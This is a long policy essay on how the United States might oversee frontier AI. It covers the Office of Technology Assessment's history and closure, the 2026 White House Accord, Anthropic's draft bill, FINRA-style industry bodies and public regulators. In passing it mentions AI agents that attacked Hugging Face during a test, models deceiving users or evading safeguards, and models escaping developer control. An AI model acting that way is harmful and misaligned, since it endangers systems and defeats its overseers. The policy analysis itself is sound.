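
Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as a permanent source of expertise and kept it for 23 years. In the 1960s, members of Congress had complained that most of the government's scientists worked for the president. During the debate on OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

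The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how carefully Congress tried to keep the office neutral. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director for up to six years but could remove him earlier. A committee chair or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. A council made up of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies could review the work. The office could require federal agencies to give it information. The law barred it from running a laboratory, so its methods differed from those of a modern testing centre, although its staff was similar.

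The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a compromise between permanent and temporary expertise. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress limited it to 143 employees. It could not afford permanent experts on every subject, so it hired outside specialists for particular studies.

The New Republic describes a typical OTA study. In 1980 Congress was considering whether to require chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace bombs. Manufacturers said the markers would be costly and ineffective. OTA reviewed the evidence and found that the markers could help investigators, but that there were real doubts about their safety and cost. It laid out the options without recommending one. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but OTA's review meant it didn't have to rely on their claims.

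The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments and other papers. In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted more lie detector tests to find out who was leaking secrets, OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably show whether a lie had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the plan and later used the findings when it restricted such tests by private employers.

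### Why Congress stopped paying

One of critics' three main complaints about OTA was that it was slow. The office gave briefings and testimony while it worked on a report, but the full report usually took 18 months or longer, and Congress had sometimes already voted by then.

The complaint of bias did more damage among Republicans. In 1984 OTA published a sceptical study of Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one of OTA's divisions of trying to discredit the plan. Three analysts reviewed the study for OTA's director and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later said OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. The United States never built the shield, which is consistent with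 OTA's doubts, but the Cold War also ended before anyone had to find out whether it would work.

The same Heritage paper praised OTA's quality controls as no less careful than those of other congressional agencies, but OTA's balanced procedures did not convince critics that its work was impartial.

In 1995 Republicans had just taken control of both chambers and wanted to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, admitted that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. His fellow Republican Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of OTA's roughly 190 jobs and moved the rest to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought this would harm the Research Service, and the merger did not happen. OTA closed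 on 29 September, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had too few users to defend it, though those it had seem to have liked it. An ordinary member of Congress could ask the Congressional Research Service for help but could not order an OTA study. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called OTA very useful and nobody called it useless.

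### What Congress lost

Packard was partly right that others could take over. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but the number fell back within a few years. The Academies' experts also try to agree on a recommendation, while OTA left the choice to legislators. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began making technology assessments in 2002 and had published 16 by April 2020. OTA's total of 750 includes many short papers, so comparing the totals exaggerates the difference, but it is still large.

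According to Takano (2024), a 2019 study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration found that the remaining agencies gave Congress too little early warning of new technologies and too few short reports and consultations with experts. The study also found that committees had 38% fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of closing OTA. Nobody seems to have shown that the closure led Congress to write worse laws, and even a revived OTA would need committee staff with time to read its reports. The New Republic, which supports reviving OTA, similarly argues that Congress gets plenty of advice on AI but has trouble telling which of it is true.

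The 2019 study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, since Congress had chosen not to for more than two decades. Takano notes that Congress acted only on the recommendation to strengthen existing agencies. GAO's technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, which Kosar calls "better than nothing".

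### Attempts to bring it back

The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could restart the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Takano has introduced several bills to update the law, and a Democratic and a Republican senator sponsored a version in 2023, according to *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, from the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján.

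On 29 October 2026, Takano tried again to revive OTA, joined by three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that their bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and address several of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help and would get a reply within 14 days. The board would have to balance the two parties' requests for full assessments as far as practicable, and the director would report each year how many the office had completed for each party.

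OTA closed because it lost its funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding, and that the most recent request was $6 million. OTA cost about $45 million a year in today's money when it closed. Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving it, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

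Like Obernolte's bill on the testing centre, this one will lapse on 3 January if it has not passed. Many Democrats want the new Congress to investigate AI companies, but they may not agree on who should do it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. An office that served all the committees would threaten those powers less.

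### What the closure shows about permanence

The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute, a bipartisan board and a good reputation, and it still closed within a year of the 1994 election. Lasting expertise on AI therefore depends at least as much on a steady budget and supporters in both parties as on a statute.

The surviving statute still had some value. Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States in 1995, then revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. A body that still exists in law is easier to restart because legislators don't have to debate its design again. But new funding cannot restore the knowledge lost when its staff left.

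### Intermediate designs

As a middle option between career staff and advisers who leave with the president, a government could give the director of a testing centre a fixed term that runs across an election. A new president would then start with a director who already knows the job, but would have less choice over who holds it, and a poor appointment would be harder to undo. The term would also need real protection against dismissal, since Trump dismissed all the members of the National Science Board in one day despite their six-year terms.

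Rotating secondments are the best answer to outdated skills and low pay. Britain's technology department already lets people from industry spend a year in the public sector, and Takano's bill would allow the new office to borrow scientists and engineers for up to a year. The drawback is a loss of institutional memory. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a secondee knows they will not stay in government (p is zero), and so has little reason to learn skills useful only there. Secondments from industry also create the same conflict of interest as Kratsios's "tours of duty". Critics make a similar complaint about American fellowships that place technologists in Congress, because some of them have links to the technology industry.

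Another design combines a small permanent staff with a committee that changes after each election. The staff would keep records and run or commission tests, and politicians would choose the committee members, who would decide what to recommend. This deals fairly well with a president's wish for advisers he trusts. But committee members who meet a few times a year may depend on the staff for almost everything they know, so the staff could steer them. The committee could also ignore the staff entirely. Publishing the technical findings separately from the recommendations would make either problem easier to spot.

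The White House would not control an office inside the legislature. Such an office need not be slow. Germany kept its counterpart to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and that office completed a parliamentary study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. But a legislative office would be far from the models and from the officials who respond to an emergency. An office like OTA could not test a model itself unless Congress changed the law, and a new majority could close it as easily as Congress closed OTA in 1995.

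A working OTA would be most useful alongside a testing centre in the executive branch. When CAISI stopped publishing in 2026, members of Congress could only ask why. The 1972 law requires executive agencies to give OTA the information it requests, so a working OTA could have requested the evaluations. The White House might have refused, but it would have had to explain why the law did not apply.

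## Oversight led by the industry, and its public alternatives

A government with few testers of its own can leave much of the testing to AI companies. The Trump administration moved in this direction in September 2026, three months after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Some AI executives would go further and create a mostly industry-funded body that could eventually keep a dangerous model off the American market. Some Democrats would rather give that power to a public agency.

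### Who writes, tests, pays and stops

Any oversight system needs someone to write the standard, test models against it, pay for the tests and, if necessary, stop a release. The table shows four ways to divide these jobs: the pledge that six companies signed at the White House, a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, a proposal from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a licensing scheme from Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal.

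| | Voluntary pledge (White House Accord) | Private audit required by law (Anthropic's draft bill) | Self-regulatory organisation (Hassabis) | Public regulator (Jayapal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes the standard** | The companies | Congress sets the duties; each company writes its own safety plan | The industry-funded body | Congress and a new federal authority |
| **Tests** | The company, with an outside auditor checking its controls | The company, then evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Government testing facilities |
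| **Pays** | The company | Presumably the company | Mostly the industry | Companies, through charter fees |
| **Can stop a release** | Only the company | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The body, once its test is compulsory | The federal government |

Companies would pay under all four designs, so industry money does not by itself make oversight private. Fees from drug companies cover much of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, but the FDA is still a public regulator. It matters more whether a company can choose its own tester, and whether it can stop paying when it dislikes the result.

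### The White House Accord

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also prevents them from hacking into other systems.
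2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any faults fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The outside auditor is probably the most useful addition, because developers already test their own models. But the Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards, and until they agree, two of them could pass audits that checked quite different things. The auditor also only has to confirm that the controls work as intended, so a company whose controls were intended to do little could still get a clean report.

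Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. A company that dismissed its auditor would break no law, though it would risk annoying a president whose administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That threat is real but unpredictable, and it works only if the president cares about the audits.

The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that the Accord does not mention government oversight. In the same article, the AI analyst Gary Marcus summarised it as a promise not to be regulated, a promise to give the public no voice, and "Trust us". According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the Accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Officials have also followed up on it, and the companies now have until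 the end of December to hire their auditors. The auditors' contracts will matter more than which auditors the companies choose, particularly the terms on what an auditor may see and publish.

### Private audits that a law requires

A legislature can require outside audits and still leave private firms to carry them out. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed an ambitious version of this, in which governments would make AI companies buy oversight from a private regulator. The government would set the required outcomes and license the regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Hadfield and Clark thought that public regulators lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulation would leave companies unaccountable to voters. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield later became one of Governor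 Newsom's advisers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses such markets alongside compulsory registers of frontier models and of AI agents.

State bills in California (SB 813 and AB 1405) and Illinois (SB 315) take up parts of this idea by giving private auditors or verifiers a role in law. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of misconduct by auditors.

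Anthropic's draft federal bill goes further in some respects. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers developers of very large models only if their yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. This duty is valuable because it makes the evaluator answer to the government as well as the client.

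The bill makes it quite hard to stop a model. The model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic lost access to two of its own models through a Commerce order in June, so it has an interest in making officials go to court first. A judge would also be a sensible check on politically motivated decisions.

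Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which also requires independent audits, would give the government more discretion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the developer's internal use of the model as well as its release.

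Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Congress has not agreed on whether to override them, so a company may end up with one set of auditors for California and another for Washington.

### The FINRA proposals

A self-regulatory organisation has more power than an auditor. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that firms must belong to it and pay for it, and that a government agency can direct or veto what it does. FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is one such body, and others cover futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. A firm can appeal against a penalty to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

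Mark Thomas, a trained lawyer who has worked in technology start-ups, proposed such a body for AI in April 2026. Google endorsed the idea in June. On 14 July Hassabis published his own version in a personal essay, and he told Axios that AI needed more systematic regulation (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wanted the body running by the end of the year.

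Within days Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal carried the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). An independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks wanted this because they feared AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI companies because they found the administration's interventions erratic. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not seen it. The sources could not say what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

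The SEC is an odd choice for judging whether an AI model can help build a weapon. Fortune (2026) explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This claim seems too strong, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the self-regulatory organisation for the electricity grid. Congress could therefore choose a different supervisor for AI, but it would have to pass a law.

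The plan seems to have stalled. The White House signed the much lighter Accord in September, and Wiles had left her post by late November. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas under discussion.

### One model's path through the Hassabis design

Suppose Northgate, an imaginary American company, has just trained a model called Heron and wants to release it on 1 July. The procedure below comes from Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

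Northgate runs Heron on a set of benchmarks chosen by the new Standards Body. Heron scores above the threshold, which makes it "Frontier-class" and Northgate a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their own networks, vet key staff and fund safety research. Hassabis expects the title to carry prestige. But a model just below the threshold is exempt, so a company in a hurry might prefer its model to score below it.

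Under the proposal, Northgate then voluntarily gives the body access to Heron "up to 30 days before release", so it could hand the model over on 1 June or 24 June. Testers from the body, federal agencies and the national laboratories examine whether Heron can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also look for signs that it deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. In the early years, Northgate and its competitors help develop these tests, so Northgate may have trained Heron on very similar problems. For this reason, Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret tests later.

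Suppose the testers get Heron to break into a copy of a hospital's network. During the voluntary stage, Northgate can fix the fault, delay the release or go ahead on 1 July anyway. Once the testing procedure has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not specify who decides when the procedure has met that standard, what counts as a pass or how Northgate could appeal, though these may be the most important parts of the scheme for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

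If a user finds a serious vulnerability in August, Northgate works with the body to fix it. If models in general become too dangerous, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Such an agreement between competitors would normally raise antitrust problems, which is one reason Thomas thinks legislation is essential.

The review comes late in a model's development. Northgate's engineers could use Heron inside the company for months before 1 June, and AI agents can do damage in that time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a check just before release might not have prevented the attack. Thomas would require safety evaluations even for models used only by their developers.

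### How paying for ratings went wrong

Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by home loans paid a credit-rating agency to grade them. Many investors relied on the grade, and some could buy only highly rated bonds. *Credit Ratings and the Unequal Costs of the 2008 Crisis* (McIntosh, 2026) argues that this arrangement contributed to the financial crisis. The official American inquiry found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

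An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. A bank plans to sell ten bonds this year and will pay an agency $1 million to rate each one. The agency suspects that the bonds are risky. If it gives them a middling grade, the bank takes all ten to a rival and the agency loses $10 million in fees. If it gives them the top grade, it keeps the fees, but there is a 5% chance that the bonds collapse together and the scandal costs it $100 million. The expected cost of a scandal is therefore $5 million, so the agency is still $5 million better off on average with the top grade. Investors, who do not choose the agency, would lose $2 billion in a collapse, which is an expected loss of $100 million.

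In this example, the agency would gain financially from honesty only if it expected a scandal to cost it more than $200 million, or if the bank could not hire another agency.

An AI auditor would have a similar problem. Only six companies signed the Accord, so an auditor that upset one of them could lose a large share of its potential business. Delaying a major model by a few weeks might also cost the developer far more than the audit, which would give the developer a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Bond investors who distrusted a rating could refuse to buy the bond, but the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack may never have dealt with the company that made the model.

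Besides the problem with their fees, the rating agencies badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An honest AI auditor could make the same kind of mistake, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks of frontier models very well.

### What FINRA's rules solve

In the example, the bank's best option was to find another agency, and FINRA removes that option. A stockbroker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA and keep paying it, even after a bad inspection. A compulsory body for AI could be similarly hard to leave. The Accord has no comparable requirement, and competition among verifiers would prevent shopping around only if the government removed lenient ones.

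FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas, and a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. The SEC hears appeals and must approve FINRA's new rules. It can also add to or delete from the rules, so even the whole board cannot rewrite them on its own to suit the members.

The protection is imperfect. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests change and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. Supervision can also fail. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and the SEC received detailed warnings about him, but his fraud continued until he confessed in 2008.

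AI also differs from stockbroking in the number of firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single firm matters much to its budget, but a body for AI might have only a handful. Thomas would limit their influence by instead charging the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. He would also have member companies elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own.

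The Cato Institute says the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door, and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and penalties.

In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body, and *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that this limit is a problem for the AI proposals. A body that can keep a model off the market would need close public supervision, but each approval and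 appeal would slow it down, and speed is one of the main reasons for choosing a private body.

Cato proposes dividing the work among private evaluators, who would specialise in particular risks under the agencies that already know those risks, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for cyberattacks. Either only a federal agency could impose penalties or block a model, or private decisions would take effect only after prompt agency review. This deals well with the constitutional problem, but competing evaluators would bring back some of the shopping around that damaged credit ratings. Cato acknowledges this risk and proposes a common federal minimum standard.

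### Five questions about the design

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they list five questions that its designers need to settle first. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy is at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Companies that fund their own evaluators can compromise the evaluators' independence. Nguyen and colleagues propose that industry money have no influence over the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. They suggest, for example, pairing the research institute RAND with a civil liberties group. This would separate industry money from oversight more cleanly than FINRA does, but it requires neutral funding, and Congress gives the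 US testing centre only $10 million a year.

*National security* raises problems that have no close parallel in finance. A body with early access to every leading model would learn things that foreign spies badly want. If intelligence agencies took it over, the public would learn little from it, but if it avoided secret work, it would miss some of the most serious risks. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which findings are made public, which go only to the developer and which are classified.

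*Legitimacy* depends partly on acceptance abroad. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not want an American body with industry funding to set international standards. Americans may also distrust a body that tests for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies but ignores jobs and privacy. The suggested remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

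Even a skilled evaluator can do little without access to the model. Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally. They also propose building a profession of evaluators with its own conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job is not just a step towards working for an AI company.

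*Measurement* is the hardest of the five, because no institutional design can fix it. Tests become too easy, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a model can change after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend basing certification on a company's processes and on continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day. That makes sense for models that change often, but it makes certification more like the Accord's audits, in which a company can have good procedures and still release a dangerous model.

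### Arguments for industry leadership

AI companies employ most of the people who can test a frontier model well. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the US testing centre's whole budget from Congress would pay for ten. An industry-funded body could offer such salaries without using taxpayers' money.

Nuclear power provides an encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from one company inspect another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and argues that it worked because the industry supplied the best experts. But the institute has always worked alongside a public regulator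 that can shut a reactor down. The article also says that companies in other industries regulate themselves partly for fear that the government will otherwise step in, and expresses doubt that the American government can still make that threat credible for AI.

Private bodies can also write rules faster. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a body like FINRA may suit AI because the technology moves so much faster than federal rulemaking, though it notes that the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies a year earlier. Thomas is more cautious and thinks a self-regulatory organisation will write one set of rules and stop unless its supervisor can demand more rules by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate.

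The argument that industry-led bodies get better access is weaker. A company may share more with a body it helped to create, but a law could give a public agency the same access. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers and evaluate their models.

Thomas also argues that, now that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, a private board that only its own members can remove may be more independent than such an agency. The events of 2026 support this argument. The White House could not have silenced such a board as easily as it silenced CAISI. The supervisor would still answer to the president, so Thomas wants courts to review the supervisor's decisions and the law to limit which rules it can edit.

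In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, William Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits the industry-led model with protecting investors while letting American markets grow faster than Europe's. Too many other things differ between the two economies for this comparison to show much. Gruver also thinks leading AI companies prefer a government regulator because it would protect them from new competitors, but Google's support for a FINRA-style body does not fit that claim very well.

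A public regulator could in principle have most of these advantages. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency charge the industry, pay market salaries and write rules quickly. But he argues that Congress has never given a public regulator all of these powers, while it has repeatedly given them to private bodies. The case for private leadership therefore depends largely on the prediction that Congress will continue to refuse public regulators this combination of powers.

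### Arguments against it

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, cites the oversight schemes Meta set up for itself from about 2018. She thinks they served mainly to fend off government scrutiny, and writes that jury trials have since revealed that Meta hid evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. The case is a good reason to be wary of self-governance with no public supervisor. It applies less to a FINRA-style body, whose inspectors would not work for the company.

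Khan also disputes the idea that no laws govern AI companies. Product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to them, and several judges have let such claims proceed. These laws can punish a company and deter others, but they are usually enforced only after somebody has been harmed, so they would not replace testing before release. Khan herself suggests that Congress consider making such testing mandatory.

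Weak sanctions are mainly a problem for voluntary schemes. An auditor under the Accord can report a fault to the company's board, whose members may also want to release on schedule. A self-regulatory organisation can impose penalties, but it might hesitate to stop its largest member's most important product. Thomas hopes rivals will want each other punished. That seems plausible when one company behaves worse than the rest, but much less so when they all want a weaker rule.

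Secrecy would also be harder to challenge at an industry-led body. FINRA is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and a similar body for AI could have stronger reasons to withhold its findings. The government's testing centre has also kept its results from the public, but members of Congress can question its officials, and the courts can order them to release records.

Self-regulation could also help the companies that are already ahead. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a self-regulatory organisation only as one part of AI regulation. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. This could happen through the membership threshold, because member companies would like to decide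 who else must bear the costs and who gets a vote. Thomas would initially set the threshold at models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and leave any change to the public supervisor.

Voters have little control over any private body. An article in Lawfare that favours supervised self-regulation reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Many of them would probably accept a private body that did the job well. But how much risk to accept for faster progress is a political question, and technical skill gives a company no special authority to answer it.

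A Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about conduct that could have helped China obtain advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP on 3 December that the episode showed why he "cannot be trusted" to go without regulation. The episode is a reason for export rules that do not depend on one executive's judgement, but only slight evidence about how well outside auditors would test models.

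### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

The companies have mostly stopped arguing against all regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all support outside testing of models before release. They also want one American-led system that could limit access to models it judges too dangerous.

Proposals for AI oversight differ on who should run it. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI the "primary institution" for federal oversight. The Los Angeles Times objects that the industry could control the centre, because nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. Membership is weak evidence of control, and the White House has so far had much more influence over the centre than the companies have. Altman praised Hassabis's plan in July, but also told Politico that he favoured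 a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits.

Amodei has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. In September he asked for evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Khan reports that he also wants an antitrust exemption so that competitors can agree to slow down, and she describes his plan as letting the companies police themselves. Anthropic's later draft bill doesn't fit that description well, because it includes legal duties and a role for the courts. But Anthropic wrote the definitions and set the high threshold for stopping a model, and under the bill other federal agencies could not suspend one.

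### Public regulators on offer

Jayapal's proposal gives the state the most control. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and all charters would need renewal every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval. Executives would certify their companies' compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

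This would give the government strong sanctions and clear responsibility. But having Congress approve each large company would invite lobbying, and Congress has struggled to pass even a $20 million bill for the testing centre. The framework also does not define "AI company", although its restrictions depend on the term. Jayapal has not yet introduced it as a bill.

Ramzanali and Lenhart make a broader case for a new expert agency. They argue that the government keeps patching old laws to deal with new technologies, and that rules for a few frontier developers would miss related problems in data collection, cloud computing and market power. An agency that covered these areas too could deal with harms that no frontier safety test would detect. But it would take longer to build, and Thomas warns that a new agency could need years to get started.

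Another proposal in Congress, from Senator Mark Warner, relies more on an existing institution and would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In early December there was still no consensus on which ideas would go into a final law, but Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier.

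### The work left for public bodies

All four designs would still need public expertise. Under the Accord, the Commerce Department's testing centre could run the same tests on every company's models to check whether one auditor was more lenient than another. It would also have to do the classified tests that most private auditors cannot. An advisory committee, ideally one whose members do not work for the six signatories, could recommend a minimum standard for the audits.

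Compulsory private audits would give the government more work. Officials would have to decide which evaluators are competent and independent, then check a sample of their work. Under Anthropic's bill, they would also receive urgent warnings that a model might soon help kill people. Someone at the Commerce Department would need to decide quickly whether such a warning was right, then defend that conclusion in court against the company's own experts.

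A self-regulatory organisation would do most of the routine testing, but its supervisor would need enough expertise to reject a bad rule. Thomas would therefore split CAISI, making the staff who evaluate models the core of a new supervising agency in the Commerce Department and leaving the work on standards and foreign models with NIST. Under Cato's plan, CAISI would instead define which models count as frontier models, set the minimum evaluation and keep the supervising agencies informed about new risks. Advisory committees could give consumers, workers and civil rights groups a say in what the self-regulatory organisation tests for.

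A public regulator would need the largest technical staff of all, and the testing centre could become its laboratory. But there is a good argument for keeping the two separate, because a regulator that has approved a model may be reluctant to find out that it made a mistake. Outside advisers would still be useful because, as at the FDA, hard decisions benefit from experts who work for neither the agency nor the applicant. Jayapal's framework includes a bipartisan council of state attorneys general to advise the new authority. They would know a lot about enforcing the law but would need others to tell them what a model can do.
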